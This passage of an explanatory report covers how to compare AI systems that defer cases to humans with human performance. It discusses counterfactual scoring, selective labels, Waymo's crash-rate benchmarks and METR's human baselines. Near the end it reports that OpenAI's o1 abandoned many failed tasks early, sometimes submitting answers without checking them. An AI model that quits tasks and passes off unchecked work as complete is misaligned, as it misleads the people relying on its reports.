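The calculation treats the 3.75% error rate on kept cases as exact. That rate is uncertain when used to forecast future cases, but allowing for this widens the range only to about 4.7% to 10.3%. It matters more that the calculation assumes the checkers are always right, future cases will resemble these ones, and the AI's provisional decision is the one it would have made if it had been acting for real. It also matters more that the calculation counts minor and disastrous errors alike. If none of the 40 audited decisions would have been disastrous, the true rate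 of disasters among handed-off cases could still be as high as 7%.

The sample has to be random. If staff pick cases that look interesting, or skip ones that take too long to check, the audit has the same weakness as the adjustment from kept cases.

### The counterfactual score

An outside evaluator often can't see what the AI would have decided on the cases it handed off. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) gives the example of an image-recognition service with a free version that declines some images and a paid version that answers them all. A customer who has tried only the free versions of two such services wants to know which paid version is better.

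They define the counterfactual score as the average score a system would get if it could not abstain. When the score is simply accuracy, this equals one minus the forced error. They prove that an evaluator can work it out from the visible answers under two conditions:

- The test cases are independent of the data used to train the system. Otherwise the system may have learned the answers to those very cases, and its decision to abstain could depend on them.
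- The system has at least some minimum chance of answering every kind of case, so its abstentions are partly random.

If the evaluator has the full input for each case, the first condition guarantees that the answers are missing at random. A hospital can meet this condition by testing with its own patients' scans, as long as the developer never had them.

The estimation method then combines two models, one that predicts the system's score on a case and one that predicts its chance of answering:

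1. Split the test cases into two parts.
2. Train both models on the first part. The model of the score can learn only from cases the system answered.
3. For each case in the second part, start with the predicted score. If the system answered, add the difference between its actual and predicted scores, divided by its predicted chance of answering.
4. Swap the two parts, repeat, and average the results over all cases.

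The division in the third step makes answered cases represent similar unanswered ones. If the system answers a certain kind of case one time in four, each answer counts four times. Statisticians call the whole procedure a doubly robust estimator. Its remaining bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so the bias is small when both models are fairly good.

Choe and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew each classifier's true accuracy. Two classifiers sorted 2,000 points into two groups, and each abstained 80% of the time near its own dividing line and 20% elsewhere. Classifier A was right on 86% of all points and classifier B on 74%. On the points they answered, A was right on 86% and B on 81%, so abstaining hid more than half of the gap.

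They repeated the simulation 1,000 times and counted how often a 95% confidence interval failed to include the true gap, which should happen in about 5% of runs. With a flexible combination of machine-learning models doing the predicting, the results were:

| Method | Intervals that missed the true gap | Average width |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted scores only | 91% | 1 point |
| Weighting answered cases only | 3% | 12 points |
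| Doubly robust | 5% | 6 points |

The first method, which extrapolates from the answered cases, gave very precise estimates that were almost always wrong. The doubly robust method failed when Choe and colleagues used simple linear models for both predictions. Neither model could capture the pattern, and the interval missed the true gap in every run. The method also began to fail when the minimum chance of answering dropped below about 20%, although that limit will differ from one problem to another.

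They also tested the method on 5,000 real photographs, using a score that takes account of the stated probabilities. When two systems shared a classifier and differed only in how they abstained at random, the true difference was zero and the interval ran from −0.014 to 0.008. When the classifiers differed, the true difference was −0.029 and the interval barely included it, running from −0.051 to −0.028.

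A high counterfactual score means the AI would do well if it answered every case, but it may also mean that many of its handoffs were unnecessary. Choe and colleagues imagine two systems that each answer 60 of 100 cases, one of which would get 90% of all the cases right and the other 80%. An older measure counts an abstention as correct when the hidden answer was wrong. It gives the weaker system the higher score, 72% to 66%, because more of that system's abstentions were necessary. That measure suits someone judging the handoff rule rather than the AI itself.

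#### Why a fixed threshold breaks the method

Most real systems hand off every case where the AI's confidence is below a fixed threshold, such as 80%. The AI never answers these cases, so the evaluator has no answers on them to learn from. The AI could have been right on 70% of them or on none, and the answers the evaluator sees would be the same.

In one of the photograph tests, the two systems used fixed thresholds, but the method still correctly showed that their counterfactual scores were the same. Choe and colleagues attribute this to luck, because the systems happened to abstain on similar images and would have scored about equally well on them.

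Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, consider random abstention impractical for systems that defer to people and work with the fixed threshold instead. If the AI's decisions on deferred cases are available, the evaluator can compare them with the person's decisions case by case. Otherwise, the evaluator can compare cases just above and just below the threshold, which should be nearly alike. Suppose the threshold is 80% confidence, and the AI is right on 79% of the cases just above it while people are right on 90% of those just below it. Deferring a borderline case then raises accuracy by about 11 points.

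This comparison is useful for deciding whether to move the threshold a little, but it doesn't help with cases where the AI's confidence is, say, 40%. Such cases may account for much of the forced error.

A random audit adds the randomness that a fixed threshold lacks. In the audit of 40 cases, each handed-off case had a one-in-five chance of being checked, regardless of the AI's confidence, so the second condition holds by design. An operator could also apply the doubly robust method to the audited cases to get a narrower range.

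### When the right answer is missing too

In the cases so far, the right answers could be obtained with effort. In some fields, though, the human's decision determines whether anyone learns them. For example, a court finds out whether a defendant would fail to return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty, and Kleinberg and others took it up again in 2018.

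D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. When the AI and a loan officer disagreed, the repayment record showed who was right only if the officer had approved the loan, because a refused loan had no repayment record.

Suppose there are 100 such refusals among 1,000 applications. In each, either the AI or the officer was wrong, and nobody knows which. The difference between their error rates could therefore fall anywhere in a range 20 percentage points wide, twice the share of cases where it is unknown who was wrong.

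#### Lenient and strict judges

*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a way to compare an algorithm with judges, based only on defendants whose outcomes are known. The method relies on some judges releasing more defendants than others. If a court assigns cases roughly at random, every judge gets about the same mix of defendants.

Two hypothetical judges each have 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, and 120 of them fail to return to court. The strict judge releases 800, and 100 fail to return. To match the strict judge's release rate, the algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk and hypothetically jails the 100 riskiest. If 40 of those 100 had failed to return, 80 failures remain among the other 800, which is 20 fewer than the strict judge had. This comparison requires no guessed outcomes, because the lenient judge released all 900 defendants and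 the court recorded whether each returned.

The method is called contraction because it shrinks the lenient judge's list. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), researchers who applied it to bail records found that algorithms could outperform some judges.

But this comparison favors the algorithm because it leaves out the 100 people the lenient judge had already jailed, perhaps for reasons visible only in the courtroom. The result therefore describes the algorithm working after a lenient judge, which is closer to combined error than to forced error. The method also can't test a release rate above the lenient judge's 90%.

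The same idea could work for handoffs. Suppose one clinic lets an AI keep 95% of its scans while another, with similar patients, lets it keep 80%. The first clinic's records would include the AI's decisions on many scans of the kind the second clinic hands off. The assumption-free range for forced error would be 5 points wide instead of 20.

Some defendants have no chance of release under any judge, for example when the law rules out bail. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the standard corrections fail for such cases, and proposes relying on the experts where they agree. If judges consistently jail a certain kind of defendant, the method assumes that those defendants would have failed to return to court. This supplies the missing outcomes, but it can't detect cases where all the judges were wrong.

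### Running the AI silently beside people

The most direct way to measure forced error is to have people and the AI each decide every case, with the AI's output hidden from the people. This is possible because, as D'Amour notes, an AI can decide a case even years after a person has, whereas a loan officer who has seen the AI's advice can't decide as if it had never appeared.

Utah's pilot would have been a good opportunity to estimate the AI's errors on handed-off cases. A physician has to authorize every request during the first phase anyway, so the AI could have recorded a provisional decision on the 28% it escalated. Comparing those decisions with the physicians' would have given the company a forced disagreement rate for little more than the cost of storage.

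The AI's output has to stay hidden until the person has decided, or the two decisions are no longer independent. But if the AI flags a probable cancer on a mammogram that the radiologist has cleared, withholding the result would be hard to justify. One solution is to have a second radiologist review strong disagreements once the first decision is on record. This protects the patient and also supplies some of the missing correct answers.

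In other cases, the right answer is known only later. A silent AI's false alarms and the radiologist's misses look the same on the day of the exam, because nobody does a biopsy in either case. Following the women for two or three years, as the Swedish and British breast-screening studies did, shows which is which in most cases.

Silent running can't replace a trial of people and AI working together, because it leaves out how people respond to the AI's advice or deferrals. D'Amour describes a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that shows how the two approaches complement each other. A randomized trial of people with and without AI advice can establish how much the advice changes the quality of their decisions, even when some outcomes are missing. The same trial can only put bounds on the quality of the AI's decisions when it works alone, though pooling data from both groups tightens those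 bounds.

### When an action changes what happens next

A silent decision about a scan is self-contained, but a self-driving car or a task agent makes a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situation it faces next.

Suppose driving software runs silently while a person drives, and at a junction the person waits when the software would have gone. From then on, the cameras show the view from a car that waited, so the software's later outputs can't be used to tell how its own turn would have ended. Silent running can therefore count how often the software and the driver disagree, but not how many crashes the software would have caused.

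Replaying the scene in a simulator without the takeover can go further, but other road users would have reacted to the change. If a simulated truck follows its recorded path exactly, it will hit a car that a real driver might have braked for. But if it always brakes in time, the software will look safer than it is.

Suppose engineers replay 100 takeovers in a simulator, and 12 end in a collision when other vehicles stick to their recorded paths but 3 do when the other drivers are simulated as alert. Publishing the range of 3 to 12 is better than publishing either number alone, although the true number could fall outside that range if the simulator gets something else wrong, such as the grip of a wet road.

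Task agents raise the same issue. In the READY test of clinical audits, Chatrath and colleagues could reuse saved runs because reviewers stepped in only after the agent had given its verdict. They note that when people intervene partway through, the evaluator has to run the agent again or simulate the rest of the run.

An agent's environment is often easier to copy than a road. If a coding agent stops at step 6 to ask which database to use, the evaluator can restore the files, tell a copy of the agent to continue without help, and see whether the final program works. The evaluator needs several runs because the agent may choose differently each time. Customer service is harder to test because someone has to play the customer, and telling the agent never to escalate may make it more reckless.

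### Why the AI shouldn't act on the audited cases

If the AI acted on a random sample of the cases it would normally hand off, the results would settle many of these questions. But its mistakes would affect real people. In the example, it would make about 9 errors on 40 such cases, while staff would make about 5.

A shop auditing refunds under $20 might accept four extra errors if it can reverse them the next day. Those errors would be indefensible for prescriptions, and nobody could justify ignoring every fifth request for a driver to take the wheel. When the stakes are high, auditors have to record the AI's decision without acting on it, or test it in a simulator, even though the evidence is weaker.

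Choe and colleagues suggest that regulators could require this kind of access. A vendor would have to give evaluators a version of its system that reveals its hidden decision on an agreed share of the cases where it abstains. The evaluators would also need to know which cases the system had abstained on. If it answered every case without marking these, they could measure the forced error but not how the AI does on the cases it hands off. The vendor could keep its model secret, and no patient or passenger would be affected by the decisions.

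## How have driverless cars been compared with people driving in the same conditions?

Waymo's driverless cars have had about 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than people driving on similar streets in the same parts of the same cities. Requests to remote staff don't distort this figure, because the car's miles and crashes count whether or not it asked for help. A fair comparison also has to account for where and when the cars drive, and for the many unreported human crashes.

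Early comparisons had too little data. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) compared driverless cars with human Uber drivers on San Francisco's streets, excluding freeways. Waymo's cars had a lower crash rate than the Uber drivers and Cruise's had a higher one, but Chen and Shladover thought the samples were too small to show whether automated driving was safer.

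### Matching a crash rate step by step

The human half of Waymo's comparison comes from police reports. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Benchmarks for retrospective automated driving system crash rate analysis*, used such reports to work out human crash rates in the areas where driverless taxis operate, and Waymo still builds on that work. The calculation has five steps:

1. Take human crashes and miles from the counties where the driverless cars operate, and keep only passenger vehicles on the same types of road. Waymo leaves out freeways.
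2. Count crashed vehicles instead of crashes.
3. Choose a kind of crash that both sets of records define in nearly the same way.
4. Add an estimate of the human crashes that nobody reported to the police.
5. Weight the human rates by how far the driverless cars drove in each place.

A driverless car company counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so its crash rate is comparable only with the number of crashed vehicles per mile that people drive, not the number of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Across the United States in 2022, people had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the lower figure would make a driverless car that was as safe as people look about 1.8 times as dangerous.

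The third step matters because companies report far smaller bumps than people do. In 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported to the federal government (excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists), each party's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Most people would never call the police about such a collision. Waymo therefore bases its main comparisons on crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag.

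Towing is a less objective sign of a serious crash, because companies tow a car that can't resume driving itself even if a person could drive it. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal reports from every company with an automated driving system (ADS). Tow trucks took away only the automated car in 791 crashes and the other vehicle in 159, even though the automated car was usually the one that got hit.

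The fourth step relies on a federal estimate that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. If police records contain only 68 of every 100, the true number is about 1.47 times the recorded one (1 ÷ 0.68). Waymo applies this correction to injury crashes but not to airbag crashes or serious injuries.

These steps follow a wider agreement on good practice, set out in *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), which gives fifteen recommendations for comparing automated cars with people. Its contributors included researchers from Waymo, Cruise, universities and insurers. Where researchers can't remove a bias, the checklist recommends that they show how much the bias could change the result or choose the assumption that makes the automated car look worse.

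### Weighting by where the cars drive

The fifth step answers the question of how often people would have crashed if they had driven the AI's miles:

- matched human rate = sum over all places of (AI's miles there × human crashes per mile there) ÷ AI's total miles

In the notation used for handoffs, this is an estimate of P_kept, people's error rate on the cases the AI keeps. Waymo's figures up to March 2026 show how it works for injury crashes:

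| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Human crashes per million miles | Crashes expected from people | Waymo's crashes per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 2.42 | 125 | 0.91 |
| San Francisco | 67.1 | 7.25 | 486 | 0.70 |
| Phoenix | 80.6 | 2.03 | 164 | 0.57 |
| Austin | 15.8 | 3.35 | 53 | 0.70 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 6.60 | 36 | 0.93 |
| All | 220.6 | 3.91 | 864 | 0.71 |

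People driving Waymo's 220.6 million miles would have had about 864 injury crashes, or 3.91 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 0.71 per million, 82% lower.

A plain average of the five human crash rates is 4.33, but it gives Atlanta as much weight as Phoenix, where Waymo drove 15 times as far. Using it would have raised the reduction only from 82% to 84%. The error could be far larger for a company that drove in one city. If a company drove only in Phoenix and crashed as often as people there, the plain average would make it look 53% safer.

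The human rates in the table are already weighted a second time, by location within each city. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (2024), by Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, all at Waymo, divided three counties into cells of about 1.27 square kilometers (half a square mile), calculated the human crash rate in each cell and weighted it by Waymo's miles there. In San Francisco, this raised the human rate by 38%, from 5.86 to 8.08 police-reported crashes per million miles, because Waymo's customers often travel through busy commercial districts. For injury crashes, the increase was 38% in San Francisco, 34% in Los Angeles and 19% in Phoenix.

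The method lowers the human crash rate when a company drives in easy places, and raises it in harder ones. Waymo drove most of its first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in and around the Sunset, a neighborhood with relatively few crashes, so the correction reduced the human rate. A comparison with the city average would have made Waymo look better in those early months. In Chandler, Arizona, where an older Waymo fleet drove 909,000 miles, the correction was only 1%. It is reasonable to be suspicious when a company's own researchers adjust the human rate upward, but Waymo publishes the mileage and human crashes for each cell, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

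### Results to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports these crash rates per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | People | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag set off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row is based on about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately because its cars haven't driven far enough for a reliable comparison.

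The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes made up nearly half of its injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and a car can do less to avoid being hit from behind.

The human rate for injury crashes fell from 3.91 to 3.77 in the three months after March, even though Waymo's driving had shifted toward cities where people crash more. That shift alone would have raised the rate to 3.96, but the rates for four of the five cities fell, perhaps because Waymo had moved into quieter neighborhoods. Waymo's percentage can therefore change from one release to the next because the human rate changed, as well as because its cars drove better or worse.

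### The insurers' institute tries another method

The best outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. It compared Waymo's driverless cars with people driving in the same areas and years, and found that the driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile.

Waymo raises the human drivers' crash count to allow for unreported crashes. The institute instead removed minor crashes from the automated cars' count. Its researchers started with federal reports from 2021 to 2024 and discarded duplicates, crashes off public roads and cases where the automation was off, which left 736 crashes. They then read the company's account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. For example, they always counted a crash if an airbag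 deployed, but usually not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene.

About 22% of the crashes passed this test, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's cars were in 89 of those crashes, 64 of them without a driver. Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. A 68% reduction implies that people had about 4 crashes per million miles. Allowing only for chance in the 64 crashes, the true reduction could be from about 59% to 75%.

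| | Waymo | Insurers' institute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Main outcome | Any injury | Crashes a reasonable person would report |
| Allowance for unreported crashes | Raises the human count | Removes minor crashes from Waymo's count |
| Matching by place | Cells of half a square mile | Same areas and years |
| Overall result | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

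The institute's 68% figure includes crashes that only damaged property, and Waymo's advantage seems to be smaller for those. When the institute counted only injury crashes, it found 81% fewer, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

The institute's results varied much more from city to city. Waymo had 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin. The Austin figure means little, because Waymo began there on a small scale in 2024. For example, if people would have had four crashes over the same distance and Waymo also had four, its true crash rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to two and a half times the human rate.

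The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss. Location may explain part of it. If the institute used an average for the whole city, applying Chen's 38% correction would raise the reduction from 35% to about 53%. Incomplete police records may also contribute. Chen and colleagues note that California police forces must report injury crashes to the state, but some report few or none of the crashes that only damaged property. That would make human drivers look safer than they are, but it can't explain why San Francisco did so much worse than Los Angeles, since both are in California.

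The institute's filter probably still favors human drivers a little. It counts driverless-car crashes that a reasonable person would have reported, but the human figures include only reported crashes, and drivers often don't report theirs because they want to protect their insurance premiums.

However, the filter also depends on judgment, and companies write the accounts. Jang had a language model apply similar rules to the federal reports, and it classified 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the institute's 21.6%. If Waymo's 64 crashes rose in the same proportion, its rate would be about 60% below people's instead of 68%. Jang also found that the model marked 7.5% of injury crashes and 17.9% of airbag crashes as not reportable because the written account omitted the injury or airbag, even though the company had ticked the box for it elsewhere on the form.

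The institute doesn't think its method can last, because someone has to read every account. It also could not calculate a crash rate for any company except Waymo, because no federal rule requires companies to publish their mileage. Cruise had 50 reportable crashes, but there is no published mileage to divide them by. The good results therefore apply to Waymo's cars, not to driverless cars in general. California's 2026 rules will help, because commercial operators must now report their mileage.

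### How much do empty cars explain?

Equally severe crashes can produce different injury figures because a robotaxi is empty between customers, while a human-driven car always has at least one person inside.

Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. To measure the effect, Jang compared the share of crashes that injured someone:

| Crashes | Share with an injury |
| --- | --- |
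| Automated cars, empty | 13.8% |
| Automated cars, occupied | 43.8% |
| Automated cars, all | 28.1% |
| Human drivers | 65.6% |

The gap between automated cars and people is 37.5 percentage points for all crashes but 21.8 points for crashes with someone in the automated car, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Jang points out that trips with passengers may also differ from empty ones in route, time and speed.

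The 42% should not be subtracted from Waymo's 82%, because the 42% applies to how often a crash hurts someone, while the 82% applies to how often injury crashes happen per mile. As a rough conversion, if empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as occupied cars' crashes, there would have been about 1.56 times as many injury crashes. Waymo's rate would have risen from 0.67 to 1.04 per million miles, which is still 72% below the human rate.

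Waymo argues that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and its rate of airbag crashes is also 82% lower than human drivers'. This is a good argument, particularly since the airbag figures include no correction for unreported human crashes. Empty cars probably don't explain much of Waymo's lower crash rate, though they do explain some of its lower injury rate.

The next table combines this adjustment with the two corrections that raise the human rate. It uses the June 2026 figures and Chen's 2024 corrections for location, so the results are approximate.

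| Assumption | People | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As published | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% lower |
| No correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 0.67 | 74% lower |
| No weighting within Los Angeles, San Francisco or Phoenix | 2.95 | 0.67 | 77% lower |
| Every car counted as if occupied | 3.77 | 1.04 | 72% lower |
| All three changes | 2.01 | 1.04 | 48% lower |

The last row understates Waymo's advantage, because people leave crashes unreported and Waymo drives in busier areas. Even without any corrections, Waymo's cars had about half as many injury crashes as people.

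In September 2026, nearly half of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger. If the same were true everywhere Waymo operates, its rate would be about 1.34 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, which is 64% below the human rate per mile driven. This figure is more relevant to a city deciding whether robotaxis should replace private cars, but less fair for comparing Waymo with human taxi drivers, who also drive without passengers.

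### Why a national average misleads

Waymo advises against comparing its cars with a national average. In the parts of San Francisco where it operated, human drivers had 8.08 police-reported crashes per million miles, about two and a half times the national figure of 3.3. A national comparison would have made Waymo's cars look worse in San Francisco than they were.

Comparisons with human drivers usually make driver-assistance systems look safer than they are. Tesla, for example, has compared the crash rates of cars using its driver-assistance software with an average for all US driving. People tend to use such software on freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, while the average also includes city streets.

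Suppose people have 4 crashes per million miles on city streets and 1 on freeways, and drive equally far on each, so their average is 2.5. A system that crashes as often as people on each kind of road, but does 90% of its driving on freeways, would average 1.3 and look 48% safer than people.

Driver age can add to the error. If the system's owners are mostly middle-aged and have 20% fewer crashes than average on any road, the rate falls to 1.04, and the system looks 58% safer. Their cars are also likely to be newer than average, with better brakes and automatic emergency braking. Researchers could correct for road type with a simple table like the one for Waymo's cities if the company published its miles and crashes separately for freeways and other roads. To correct for age, they would need to know who was driving.

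Drivers also decide when to use these systems, whereas Waymo's cars have no driver to make that choice. Someone might switch the software off before a difficult junction and then crash there. Under Tesla's method, that crash counts as ordinary human driving unless it happens within five seconds of the software being switched off. The software's crash rate therefore covers the miles drivers trusted it with, just as a diagnostic AI's error rate on the cases it keeps leaves out the patients it refers.

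### Conditions that remain unmatched

Waymo's published comparison does not adjust for time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are yearly averages. This probably puts Waymo at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues found that its cars did 40.5% of their San Francisco driving between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., when crashes are more common, compared with 24.1% for people. Adjusting for time of day alone would have raised the human rate by 5% for injury crashes and 16% for airbag crashes. The human data for this calculation were from 2016, so the size of the effect could have changed.

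Waymo's cars drive in ordinary rain and fog but stop when fog, rain or blowing sand becomes too heavy. The human figures include crashes by people who keep driving in those conditions. This tilts the comparison in Waymo's favor, though probably not by much in the cities where it operates. If 1% of human driving took place in such weather, at three times the usual crash rate, it would raise the human average by only 2%. The effect could be much larger in a city with long, snowy winters, but none of Waymo's results so far come from one.

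Weighting the human crash rate by location doesn't account for differences between streets within each area. Half a square mile of a city can contain both a quiet back street and a dangerous six-lane road. Suppose people drive the same number of miles on each, and crash 2 times per million miles on the back street and 8 times on the six-lane road, for an average of 5. A car that never used the six-lane road, and crashed as often as people do on the back street, would look 60% safer than people. There is little sign that Waymo avoids dangerous streets on a large scale. In 2024 its cars could use nearly all roads with speed limits up to 50 mph, apart from freeways and similar roads. Where weighting by location changed the human crash rate most, the rate went up, so weighting by smaller areas might well raise it further. A street-by-street comparison would be better evidence, but the human data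 aren't detailed enough for one.

Waymo compares its cars with all drivers, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That is the right group for estimating what happens when a robotaxi replaces an average trip, but a sober, attentive driver in a new car is a tougher standard. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that tested the effect of newer cars, using 25 million miles of Waymo driving. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars made little difference. Nobody has comparable mileage data for sober drivers.

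#### The freeways Waymo left

The largest gap is freeway driving. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because it had driven too few freeway miles for a reliable result. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, now provides human crash rates for freeways, but the comparison still needs enough freeway data from Waymo.

That half will take longer to collect than the company had hoped. Fox Business reported in *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* that Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026 to update its software after problems in construction zones, while its cars kept driving on surface streets. Freeway rides later resumed, but the problems recurred. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly driven into active work zones. The department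 called this "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

Waymo then paused freeway driving across the country. Its cars had been driving on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

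A regulator that keeps driverless cars off a type of road excludes a whole class of cases in advance. Keeping them off freeways will not change Waymo's 82% figure, because the figure never included freeways. It would therefore be wrong to apply the figure to a trip that a person would make by freeway.

The episode also shows that a crash rate can be a poor measure of some kinds of bad driving. When a car enters a closed lane and hits nothing, Waymo's record gains miles but no crashes. Regulators acted on a handful of such events on freeways long before there were enough freeway miles to compare crash rates. That seems sensible, because a single crash with a road crew at 65 mph could kill several people.

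### The car and its remote staff

Waymo's crash rate measures the combined error of its software and remote staff, and the crash rate of human drivers in matched conditions measures the error of people driving without the AI. Those are the right two figures to compare when deciding whether Waymo's service makes the streets safer.

Waymo counts only miles without a human driver, so its record leaves out one kind of handoff. If an employee drives a stranded car back to the depot, neither those miles nor any crash along the way would count. Such trips are probably too short to affect the result much.

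To judge the software alone, researchers would need to know what the cars would have done if remote staff had not answered their requests. Nobody has published that, but we can calculate how many crashes the staff would have to prevent for the software alone to be as dangerous as human drivers. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and the driverless cars have 0.67, so the staff would have to prevent 3.1 per million miles. Over 271.3 million miles, that is about 840 crashes, or between four and five for every one that happened.

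Remote agents reply too slowly to stop a crash that is about to happen, so even without their help, the software is probably much safer than people at avoiding injury crashes on surface streets.

Comparing injury rates does not show whether driverless cars could run a taxi service without staff to answer their requests for help. A confused car that got no answer would often stay where it was, perhaps blocking a fire engine. Removing the staff might barely change the number of injuries but leave many more cars stopped in traffic.

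## How can medical AI and task agents be compared with people on the same cases?

Researchers can give the same scan or programming task to an AI and a person, so they don't have to estimate a human error rate from police reports, as Waymo's researchers do. They still have to choose which cases both sides decide, what each side may use, and how to count a case that either side declines. Well-known human baselines (the human scores that researchers compare an AI with) fall short on at least one of these choices.

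### A design in seven steps

Suppose a hospital wants to compare a scan-reading AI with its radiologists. The same steps work for a task agent, with tasks in place of scans.

1. List the cases before the AI sees any of them, for example the next 1,500 scans in order of arrival. Every scan stays on the list, whatever happens to it later.
2. Label the difficulty of each case in advance, using image quality, the patient's age or a rating by doctors who take no further part.
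3. Run the AI on every case. Record whether it kept the case, who started any handoff and why, and what the AI would have decided, as in a random audit.
4. Draw a random sample of both kept and handed-off cases. Have people decide them without seeing the AI's answer or knowing whether it handed the case off.
5. Give both sides the same information, tools and time.
6. Have judges mark all the answers against one standard without knowing which side produced them.
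7. Report error rates at each level of difficulty as well as overall.

The AI's own confidence can't serve as the difficulty label in step 2. If a confidence threshold determines which cases the AI keeps, every kept case would be labeled "easy", leaving no hard kept cases to compare. Two AIs would also have different sets of hard cases.

A label fixed in advance still has to track difficulty. Researchers often label software tasks by how long they take people. But Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 such tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that those taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those taking 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with human time. Sorting tasks of 2 to 30 minutes by human time would therefore do little to correct for case mix.

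The sample in step 4 may need weighting. In the worked example with 1,000 cases, people erred on 1.9% of the kept cases and 11.5% of the handed-off ones. If half of the sample came from each group, their unweighted error rate would be 6.7%. The correct figure is 3.8%, because only a fifth of all cases were handoffs. A sample with many handed-off scans may also contain more disease than usual, and people miss fewer targets when targets are common. Keeping the natural mix is safer if the budget allows.

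### Three comparisons and the cases they need

The design allows three comparisons, each of which answers a different question. The rates below come from the worked example.

| Comparison | Question it answers | Error rates | Cases per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI against people on kept cases | Should the AI be deciding these cases? | 3.75% and 1.9% | About 1,200 |
| AI against people on all cases | Which is better at the whole job? | 7.6% and 3.8% | About 580 |
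| AI plus people against people alone | Does using the AI reduce errors overall? | 5.3% and 3.8% | About 3,000 |

Comparing the AI's 3.75% on kept cases with people's 3.8% on all cases answers none of these questions.

The last column comes from a standard formula for two separate groups of cases with true error rates p₁ and p₂:

- n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size, called the study's power, at 80%. For the kept cases, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0545 ÷ 0.000352, or about 1,200 cases per group. The AI would make about 46 errors and people about 23.

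If the AI and people decide the same cases, the study needs at most about 1,200 kept cases in total instead of 2,400. It needs fewer if they tend to get the same cases wrong, because only cases that exactly one of them gets wrong help show a difference between their error rates. For example, about 830 would be enough if the AI also got wrong half of the cases that people got wrong. At 80% coverage, the hospital's list of 1,500 scans would supply about 1,200 kept cases.

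The comparison needs enough different cases. Ten doctors who each read the same 120 scans make 1,200 decisions, but 120 scans may be too few to include the kinds that lead to errors.

The third comparison also needs people who receive the handoffs as they would at work, with the usual message and notes. The people in step 4 decide from scratch, but clinicians may do worse after a deferral, as some did in the study of respiratory failure. A randomized trial such as MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, makes this comparison directly.

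### What happened to failed attempts in METR's baselines

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has timed people on many of the software tasks it gives to AI agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses these times to measure an AI's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds in 50% of attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by people who succeeded at it, which limits the influence of very long times.

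People's failed and abandoned attempts are therefore left out of the data. For the largest group of tasks, Kwa and colleagues started with about 460 human attempts and kept 286. The others failed or had a problem such as the use of banned AI tools. But every failed AI run counted, including those in which the AI gave up. The researchers examined 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and found that in 16 the AI had abandoned the task early, which included submitting an answer without checking it.

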